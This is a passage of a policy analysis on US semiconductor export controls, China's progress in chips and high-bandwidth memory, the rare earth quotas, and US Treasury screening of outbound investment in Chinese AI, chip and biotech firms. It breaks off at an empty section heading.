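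The study of the 2007 rule partly addresses this. It still found a rise in patents when it compared companies in similar industries. The Chinese authorities also granted more invention patents, and since 2008 these have required an invention to be new worldwide. The affected companies therefore probably did invent more, though the 41.3% figure may overstate the increase.

### Gains for Chinese suppliers

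Despite these differences, the evidence consistently points to gains for Chinese suppliers of the restricted companies. The 2007 study found such gains, and the World Bank's data show a modest rise in patents in fields that supply ideas to the restricted ones. For example, when the United States restricts semiconductor companies, Chinese inventors file slightly more patents in the technologies behind semiconductors. Patenting falls in fields that build on the restricted technology.

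Data on commercial relationships show the same shift. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, found that restricted Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones and bought more from their existing suppliers in other countries.

A chipmaker on the Entity List may therefore shrink while the Chinese companies that supply its tools and materials gain orders and experience, as the backfire argument predicts. None of these studies can show whether the suppliers' gains outweigh the losses further down the supply chain. The World Bank study calls the rise in upstream patents modest, and it traces links between technologies through patent citations rather than sales.

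### Costs to American companies

The restrictions also hurt the American companies that had supplied the Chinese targets. The New York Fed paper examined 156 of these suppliers. From ten days before the announcement to twenty days after it, their shares fell 2.5% more than the market's movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment fell in the following years, and banks tightened lending to them.

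American suppliers pulled back further than the law required. They ended more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list and formed roughly 60% fewer new ones in China, probably because they feared that an unlisted buyer would pass the goods on. Three years later they had not found replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. These losses have probably spread as the rules have grown. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

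CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no sign that the controls had reduced research by lowering revenue at 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Andreas Schumacher, who wrote it, grouped the companies by whether they had told investors that the controls affected them, then compared the two years before each set of controls with the two years after. After Huawei's listing in 2019, research spending rose by about 30% in both groups, while patent filings rose by 21% among affected companies and 12% among the others. After the October 2022 controls, affected companies raised research spending by 68% and the others by 27%. Patent figures for the later period were not yet available, because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months.

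Schumacher's study doesn't show that the controls encouraged research, because the affected companies were selling advanced AI chips and the machines to make them just as demand for AI took off. Schumacher offers this demand as an explanation, along with government subsidies and the companies' large market shares. He also chose the 30 companies from a stock index as it stood in September 2024, so a company that had dropped out by then would be missing. The study does show that leading chip companies could withstand the controls during an exceptional boom, but not how much they would have spent on research with the Chinese market fully open, or what would happen in a slump.

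The two American findings can be reconciled. A company's market value falls when investors expect it to earn less, but a profitable company can earn less and still maintain its research budget. The New York Fed paper found no significant fall in capital spending either. It also covers many industries, while the chip companies in Schumacher's sample had unusually good alternatives to Chinese customers.

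Defenders of controls object that lost sales are the wrong measure. In CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, they reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the economists behind the New York Fed paper, that American companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. An American company could earn less and still be better off than if it had helped a Chinese rival reach the frontier and take its customers worldwide. This is a fair point about the policy's purpose, but it assumes that controls also block non-American sources. The surge in European and Japanese equipment sales shows that the early chip controls did not.

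### China's rare earth quotas

China has set off a similar response in other countries by restricting exports of rare earths. These are 17 metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny quantities, in magnets, batteries, catalysts and electronics. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and during a dispute with Japan that September it reportedly stopped shipments altogether. Prices of individual metals rose between 10 and 45 times.

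Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found a surge of patents outside China for ways to use rare earths more efficiently or do without them. Companies including Toyota, Honda and Hitachi announced such efforts in 2010. Industries that depended more on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries in the same country. If an industry's dependence was one standard deviation above average, its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster between 2010 and 2018, or about 3% over the eight years. Industries that depended on rare earths in China, where supplies were still plentiful, saw no such gain.

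The paper explains this with a model in which companies choose where to direct their research. When an input is hard to replace, a rise in its price makes it very profitable to find ways of using less of it. If enough companies do so, their costs can end up lower relative to other industries' costs, even while the input remains expensive. In the model, this adjustment removes almost all of the economic loss the quotas would otherwise have caused abroad.

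Foreign countries did much less to replace China as a supplier. New mines took years to open, and Mountain Pass in California closed again soon after restarting because its owner went bankrupt. China lifted the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, but it still does about 90% of the world's processing. The restricted countries therefore learned to use less of the product but not to make it themselves. Chinese AI developers could respond similarly to a chip shortage by writing software that needs fewer chips, and counting semiconductor patents would not measure that response.

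The comparison with chips is imperfect because the companies that responded best to the quotas were in Europe and Japan and already had strong research departments, while many Chinese chip and equipment makers started well behind the companies they were trying to replace. The World Bank study suggests that this difference matters, since it found that strong innovators withstood listing better.

### What patents leave out

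A patented method or device need not work well enough to sell. A Chinese toolmaker could file dozens of patents on parts of a lithography machine and still be unable to build one that runs reliably day and night. A chip factory has to carry out hundreds of steps so precisely that most of the chips on each wafer work. Much of the skill lies in settings, maintenance routines and experience that companies prefer to keep secret, so a toolmaker could also make great progress on a production line and patent very little of it.

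Citations help separate important patents from trivial ones, but they take time to build up. The World Bank study counts citations from the first three years after a patent's publication, which makes it a poor guide to the effects of the 2022 controls. Citations to a company that loses its American partners may also fall partly because fewer American inventors know its work.

An average across many firms also can't show how the most advanced ones are doing. The 2007 study covers more than 10,000 importers, most of them far from the frontier of their field, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. Whether China can make advanced AI chips depends on a few companies, including Huawei, SMIC and their main suppliers. Patents could rise 40% across thousands of manufacturers whether those few succeed or fail. Judging their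 progress requires data on what their factories produce, in what quantity, and how many of the chips work.

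## How far has China's chip industry come, and what leverage is left?

China has about half of the world's capacity for making older chips, but no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. The industry's maturity varies across the supply chain, so foreign governments have much more leverage over some layers than over others.

### Progress layer by layer

China's capacity for making older chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell. But Chinese producers supplied only about 30% of all the chips the country used in 2025, against a government target of 70%. Advanced processors and memory presumably make up much of the shortfall.

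Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market was 10–15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In etching and thin-film deposition, which carve and coat the layers of a chip, their share has reached 40%. CSIS counts the 35% as beating a Made in China 2025 target of 30%. But that target applied to tools for 20–14 nanometre processes, and CSIS thinks the recent gains probably came from tools for older ones.

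Lithography is much further behind. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to a 2026 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI. That is half the density of the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

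China's two main memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, had a record year in 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to make than ordinary memory because it requires stacking memory chips. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun producing small quantities of an advanced version, HBM3E. At the end of October, 20% to 30% of its output worked, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026). CXMT reportedly planned to start production despite the low yield because memory was so scarce in China.

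Chinese companies are strongest in AI models. In January 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the leading American models of the time. But DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint. It tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete the run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It then went back to Nvidia's chips.

| Layer | Position in 2025–2026 | Stage |
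|---|---|---|
| Older chips | About half of world capacity | Self-supplying |
| AI models | Competitive, but short of computing power | Self-supplying |
| Ordinary memory | Record year for CXMT and YMTC | Late substituting |
| Chipmaking tools | 35% of the home market | Substituting |
| AI chips | About half of the home market or more, with weaker products | Substituting |
| HBM | Small quantities, low yields | Dependent, starting to substitute |
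| Advanced lithography | A reported prototype | Dependent |

### Huawei since 2019

After the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, the company seemed to be in irreversible decline. By 2024 it was selling phones with advanced chips again. Its Pura 70 series contained 33 components from China and only 5 from elsewhere, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The article treats the recovery as a sign that controls cause only a short setback.

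Huawei's AI chips relied much more on foreign suppliers. Huawei used shell companies to order dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. CSIS puts the total at 2 million, while *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts it at nearly 3 million. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor contains two dies, so either figure is enough for at least a million processors. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025, but China could not have made nearly as many on its own.

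In 2026 Huawei began moving to the Ascend 950, a processor that depends much more on SMIC. Its two dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because defects occur evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. The 950 has less processing power than the chip it replaces. The first version, the 950PR, probably uses a cheaper kind of memory instead of HBM and moves data half as fast as the 910C. Huawei has given up some performance for a chip that Chinese factories can make.

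Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to the market research company IDC, cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

### How much computing Huawei produces

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. It based this on how many chips each source of memory could support, then converted the chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. An Ascend 950 equals about half an H100, and a 910C about 0.8. The last column of the table applies those ratios to Epoch AI's chip counts.

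| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei will produce a quarter as many chips, each on average about one-seventh as powerful, so its total computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

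The estimate of smuggling is the weakest part. Epoch AI derived it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and calls the result highly speculative. The conversion also relies on paper specifications, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because its programming software, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. It plans systems of up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. However, distant chips in a system that large can't all exchange data at full speed.

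McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025 using a different method. He doubled published estimates of Huawei's production to be safe. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025, which McGuire had treated as an aggressive assumption. He seems to have underestimated Huawei's factories and suppliers, but Nvidia is so far ahead that this hardly changes the comparison.

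### Why memory is the constraint now

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. Huawei will then have to rely on Chinese HBM, smuggling and chips that do without HBM. If it used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have almost 200 times as much computing power, a much wider gap than in the 2026 total, because Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte.

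Chinese HBM production should then grow quickly. Epoch AI uses an outside forecast that CXMT will raise the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. In that case Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory as Huawei, down from 73 times. But its computing power per gigabyte would rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times, so its total computing power would still be about 100 times Huawei's. By then Huawei's weaker processors would limit it nearly as much as its shortage of memory.

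Those processors will improve slowly because SMIC can't print much smaller transistors without better lithography machines. The process that Huawei will probably use in 2028 is only 20% denser than the current one. Most of the gains Huawei has promised must therefore come from larger dies or more dies per package, and both increase the risk of defects. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, but its dies are denser. Huawei's first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is due in late 2028.

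Smuggling memory wouldn't close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as its domestic suppliers provided, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The forecasts for 2028 are less certain than those for 2026, partly because Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory its next flagship chip will have.

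### Market share and total computing

Critics of the controls point to Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market. Its former chief executive Jensen Huang said it had about 95% of the market before the controls shut it out, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 put Nvidia at 34% and Huawei at 28%. Four other Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip unit, had 19% between them. The remaining 19% went to companies that the press reports don't name, so the Chinese share is between 47% and 66%.

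Other counts differ widely from IDC's. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* reports that Nvidia's share has "effectively collapsed to zero" and that Morgan Stanley expects Huawei to take 62% of the domestic market in 2026. Morgan Stanley may be counting only Chinese suppliers, since Huawei accounts for about 60% of shipments by the five named in reports on IDC's figures. Huawei's Eric Xu says its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but IDC's half-year figures show Nvidia slightly ahead. The Chinese news site Phoenix notes in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026) that IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include its newest chips, the B200 and B300.

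This is consistent with the estimates of total computing, because a company can gain market share when the market shrinks. Chinese customers received about 2 million AI chips in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia. If Nvidia's chips had never arrived and nothing had replaced them, Huawei's share would have been 43% instead of 28% with no increase in its production, and China would have had a third fewer chips. Domestic companies can therefore win most of a closed home market while the country falls further behind in computing.

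Training the largest models takes a great deal of computing power, and Nvidia still dominates that work in China, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Running finished models for customers is less demanding, and Huawei's and Cambricon's newest chips do it 50% to 150% faster than Nvidia's H20.

Market share matters more in the long term because it gives a supplier revenue and experience. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. DeepSeek has spent months rewriting its core code for Huawei's CANN software, and Epoch AI thinks such work could help Huawei improve faster than its chips' specifications suggest. But Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

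### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

The Chinese government is also restricting purchases of Nvidia chips. After Washington eased its rules on the H200, Beijing told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports of advanced AI chips. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Beijing later allowed some H200 imports. Several large internet companies have each obtained about 10,000, according to Reuters.

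In early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly two-thirds of the processing power of Huawei's entire output for the year. The Chinese government was giving up a lot of computing power to reduce its reliance on American technology.

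In December 2025, McGuire thought instead that China was almost certainly refusing the weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing held back most of the better chips after Washington approved them. It may still be bargaining for something more advanced, but it now seems more likely that it wants to protect Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

This makes it harder to estimate how much of the market Nvidia would regain if Washington dropped its controls. The controls shut Nvidia out first, but by the time Washington allowed it to sell the H200, Beijing had begun to promote Chinese chips. Any Chinese ban would remain in place after Washington lifted its own.

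### What the controls caused

The best evidence that controls sped up substitution is the timing. China had subsidised its toolmakers since 2014, yet they had only a small share of the home market in 2021, mainly because Chinese factories did not want their products. The Chinese toolmakers' share has more than doubled since the controls began. American toolmakers told CSIS that Chinese factories were redesigning production to avoid using American machines, and that sales to China were growing much more slowly than they otherwise would have.

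But the controls didn't necessarily cause the changes that followed them. China has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on its chip industry and ordered some companies to buy domestic products. In 2024 it reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Shivakumar and his co-authors attribute the shift to the controls but concede that comprehensive data on localisation don't exist. They also say that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the controls began, but the main controls came only in October of that year and so can't explain most of the fall.

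The evidence that controls held back China's most advanced chips is more direct, because the shortages match what the controls forbid. Huawei bought dies through shell companies, which it would have had little reason to do if SMIC could have made enough of them. Huawei also redesigned its processor around smaller dies and put ordinary memory in half of its 2026 production.

Without controls, Chinese companies would very probably have more computing power today and fewer Chinese-made chips. They could have bought Nvidia's best products, and Huawei could have kept using TSMC. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. None of these analyses estimates how good Chinese toolmakers would have become by the 2030s without the controls. CSIS's critics expect the setback to be short, but much of their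 evidence comes from laboratory announcements of technologies far from mass production, such as a carbon nanotube chip. Epoch AI's production estimates stop in 2030, when the benefits of a protected home market may only be starting to show.

### Where leverage remains

Withholding older chips from China would now achieve very little. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives foreign governments the most leverage in the short term. Processors with stockpiled or smuggled HBM account for about 43% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei can replace that supply only with more smuggled or Chinese-made HBM, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT needs imported equipment to expand. This leverage should weaken as CXMT's yields rise.

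Lithography should remain a chokepoint for longer, but Huawei is trying to work around it by stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that a phone chip partly built this way in 2026 has 54% more transistors for its area and uses 41% less power. The first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a factory where 70% of small phone dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of the largest AI dies would. If the factory stacked untested dies in pairs, about half of the phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of the AI stacks would.

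Most of the machines needed to bond two layers together are not under export controls, though some machines for etching and filling the vertical connections are. Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Restricting these machines would be easier now than later, since the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own version in March 2026.

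## How does screening investment abroad work, and what has it achieved?

Export licences can cover the machines and memory that Chinese chipmakers still lack, but not the expertise that comes with what Kilcrease called smart money. Venture capitalists may join a start-up's board, introduce it to its first large customers and help recruit a finance chief. President Biden's executive order of August 2023, which began American screening of outbound investment, listed such benefits, including prominence, help with management, networks of investors and skilled people, access to markets and easier access to further finance. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the latest proposal, still cites these "intangible benefits" in explaining the programme.

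Supporters of screening disagree about whether the money matters as well as the know-how that comes with it. Kilcrease saw little point in withholding passive capital, but Congress has spoken of stopping rivals from exploiting American capital. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says in ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". The answer affects which deals are worth forbidding. A small stake held by a well-connected investor does more harm than a pension fund's large holding of listed shares if know-how matters most, but less if capital does.

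### From executive order to statute

The 2023 order named one country, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), and three fields: semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury Department proposed detailed rules in July 2024 and published the final version that November, which took effect on 2 January 2025. The rules forbid investments that pose what Treasury calls a particularly acute threat to national security and require investors to notify the department of certain others. Treasury does not review deals case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is forbidden, and they face a penalty if they get it wrong.

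The order relied on emergency powers, so a later president could have withdrawn it. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence law. The law firm Steptoe notes that the executive branch still has wide latitude over the details. The act's provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at least five times the speed of sound, to the three original fields, and allows Treasury to add more. It also extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Critics cited in *COINS Act* (2026), an article on Military.com, expect this extension to matter less because American sanctions already apply to those countries.

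Congress also authorised $150 million for Treasury in each of the next two fiscal years, which the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reads as a sign that enforcement will grow. Investors will be able to ask Treasury confidentially whether a planned deal is covered (Latham & Watkins, *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2025), which should help because they classify their own deals.

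The act leaves the 2025 rules in force until Treasury replaces them, which it must do by 13 March 2027. Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December.

### One deal under both sets of rules

Suppose a Californian venture firm wants to pay $8 million for 10% of a start-up in Hangzhou. The start-up writes software that controls warehouse robots, and it trained its largest model with 2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

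The firm would first check whether the 2025 rules apply to it. They do, because it is an American company and therefore a US person. Investing through a fund it controls in Singapore would not exempt it. A US person must notify Treasury of a deal by a foreign company it controls if it would have to report the same deal as its own, and must take all reasonable steps to prevent a deal that it would be forbidden to make itself.

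The firm would then check whether the recipient is a "covered foreign person", such as a business based in China that works in one of the listed fields. The firm is expected to make a reasonable and diligent inquiry into what the start-up does, so not asking doesn't protect it. Buying shares in such a company or setting up a joint venture with one is a covered transaction.

The technology then determines whether the firm must notify Treasury or drop the deal. The 2025 rules sort AI systems by their intended use and the amount of computing used to train them. They forbid investment in a company if its system is meant for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify Treasury of a deal if training took more than 10²³ operations. Some uses also require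 notification regardless of the amount of computing, and *美財政部對外投資安全計畫首開罰 業者對中敏感技術投資面臨高額監管* (方, 2026) lists cybersecurity, digital forensics and robot control among them. The Hangzhou start-up meets the computing and robot control tests for notification, but neither test for a ban.

Finally, the firm would check for an exception. The main one covers publicly traded securities. Treasury issued further guidance on it in December 2025, according to Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026). Another covers small passive stakes in investment funds. Neither applies to a private purchase of shares in a start-up. The firm could complete the deal but would have to notify Treasury within 30 days of completing it.

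Under the October 2026 proposal, the investor and the recipient would still be covered, but the deal would be illegal. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the proposal forbids investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", the administration's term for an AI system. The amount of computing and the software's purpose would no longer matter. The table shows what happens if the Chinese company in the example does something else, assuming it is on no government list unless stated.

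| Chinese company | 2025 rules | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse-robot software, 2 × 10²³ operations | Notify | Forbidden |
| Customer-service chatbot, 10²² operations | No duty | Forbidden |
| General-purpose AI model, 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Designer of ordinary chips | Notify | Notify |
| The same designer, on the Pentagon's 1260H list | Notify | Forbidden |
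| Maker of antibody drugs | No duty | Forbidden |

Both sets of rules would generally still allow investors to buy these companies' ordinary shares on a stock exchange. This fits the view that investors' know-how matters more than their money, since buyers of listed shares rarely advise management.

Press reports disagree about whether the new rule would cover investments of $50,000 or less. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News says it would not. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says that these investments are exempt only from the duty to notify, and that forbidden deals remain illegal. The difference matters for "angel" investors, who make the first small investments in a start-up and often bring more advice than money.

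### Why the computing thresholds would go

Treasury is dropping the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single measure to pick out the advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). DeepSeek shows the problem. The company reported that the model underlying R1 used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives

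6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. Under the computing test alone, an American fund could have bought a stake in the developer of a model that roughly matched the best American ones, and then notified Treasury. A lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek, but Treasury would have had to keep lowering it as developers learned to do more with less computing.

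Computing thresholds also work poorly for venture capital. Investors often back a company before it has trained a large model, when their help is most useful but there is little computing to measure. A rule based on intended use has a similar weakness, because a start-up's plans change and the same vision software can guide a delivery robot or a military drone.

The drawback of a flat ban is its breadth. Rhodium says the proposal's definition covers anything that runs on an AI model, including agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. As more products come to contain AI, the rule could become a ban on funding most new Chinese technology companies. It would spare investors from having to estimate the size of a company's training run, but it would also block many deals that pose no plausible military risk.

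### What else the proposal adds

The biotechnology ban is almost as broad. It covers companies that use biological systems to make dangerous agents and toxins, explosives, new materials, biofuels or pharmaceutical compounds, including vaccines and antibodies. It also covers brain-computer interfaces, biomanufacturing equipment and several kinds of laboratory technology. Treasury proposed prohibitions that mostly have no technical limits. Rhodium had expected it to start by requiring notification, so that officials could learn about the risks, and to forbid at most a few niches with clear military uses.

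The law firm Wiley quotes Treasury's reasons in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). They include biological weapons, risks to American supply chains and "indigenization", meaning that rival countries learn to make technologies with military and surveillance uses themselves. Slowing import substitution is therefore one of the programme's stated aims, at least in biotechnology.

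In semiconductors, the proposal follows the chokepoints more closely. It would forbid investment in Chinese producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the older chip-printing machines that China still depends on. It would also forbid investment in companies that make optical components for AI data centres. Investors would have to notify Treasury of deals with companies that make, test or assemble any other chips. An American investor's help could be valuable to a company trying to raise the yield of its memory stacks, so this part of the proposal is easier to justify than a ban on funding chatbots.

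The proposal also adds to the legal consequences of the 1260H list, on which the Defense Department names what it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The list is named after a section of the defence law for 2021, and until now its main legal effect has been to bar companies from Pentagon contracts. Under the proposal, a deal that would otherwise need only a notification becomes illegal if the target, or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries, is on the list. A chip designer with no military business could lose its American investors because a sister company is listed.

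Treasury also wants to stop companies from escaping the rules by moving their registered address. Its proposal would cover any company whose management a Chinese person or government body can direct, by contract or otherwise, and Treasury would consider where a business mainly operates. Rhodium thinks this is a response to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and left Treasury struggling to justify its review of an American firm's investment. The change would also cover many Chinese biotech companies registered in the Cayman Islands.

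The proposal would also give American executives at foreign companies new duties. Today, an American director of a European drug company only has to stay out of decisions on deals that would be illegal for a US person. Under the proposal, that director would also have to personally report to Treasury any notifiable deal he or she knowingly directs. Foreign companies might respond by keeping Americans out of their Chinese business altogether.

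### What the programme has achieved so far

Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or roughly five a month. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors. The notifications show that some American money still flows to Chinese chip and AI companies and that some investors comply. They are of little use for measuring deterrence, because an investor who abandons a forbidden deal has nothing to report.

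The first penalty concerned a small deal. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi failed to notify Treasury, which fined it $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) reports that Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October. Officials found the deal through routine monitoring and did not accuse Noematrix of anything, and Treasury has not explained how it set the fine, according to 方 (2026), in *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰*.

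FTI Consulting's *Rethinking Outbound Investment Compliance* puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Amidi therefore paid a little over half the maximum, and more than twice what its fund had invested. A penalty of that size gives a small investor a strong reason to file a form. On a $100 million deal the maximum would be $200 million, and Treasury can also force an investor to sell a forbidden stake.

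The case is also relevant to the dispute about capital and know-how. If the investment helped Noematrix at all, it probably did so through contacts rather than money. A robotics company could easily have found $92,478 elsewhere, but Amidi is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a well-known start-up accelerator that introduces young companies to large ones. Under the October proposal, the deal would have been illegal even if Amidi had reported it, because Noematrix develops AI.

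Most of the large fall in American venture investment in China came before the programme. According to PitchBook, which tracks private investment, it fell by about 70%, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, the year before Biden signed his order. Beijing had cracked down on its internet companies in 2021, and pandemic lockdowns were hurting the economy. Some investors may also have been anticipating American restrictions, which Congress was already debating. In June 2023, two months before the order, Sequoia, one of the largest American venture firms, announced that its Chinese arm would become a separate business.

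American investment in China had already fallen before the programme began, so the programme did not cause that decline. It may still have kept American investors from returning after January 2025, when DeepSeek's success made Chinese AI companies attractive again. To test this, researchers would need to compare American investment in the fields covered by the rules with investment in other Chinese industries that had become equally attractive, but such industries are hard to find because of the AI boom.

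### Does China need American investors?

Chinese AI companies raised most of their money without American participation even when it was easy to get. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 2,299 investments in these companies between 2015 and 2021, and American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17%. Those 401 deals accounted for 37% of all the money raised, but that figure includes money from Chinese and other co-investors, so the American share was lower. Chinese chipmakers also have large state subsidies. This supports the critics' argument that China can replace American capital, but capital is not the only thing at stake.

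The reply is that state funds are poor at guiding companies. An official who manages a subsidy programme has little experience of selling software abroad and may have political reasons to keep a failing company alive. The World Bank study of the Entity List gives some indirect support for the value of personal ties, since listing reduced patents only at companies that had worked with American inventors. But those ties were with co-inventors, and the study doesn't show that losing an investor on the board does similar damage.

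Much of the investors' know-how has also moved to China. Sequoia's Chinese arm kept its staff and their contacts when it separated from the firm, and now competes for deals as HongShan. Chinese founders can find investors in Beijing or Shanghai with long experience of building technology companies. Screening would have denied China more of this expertise in 2005, when its venture industry was young, than it can now.

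### The cost in information and market share

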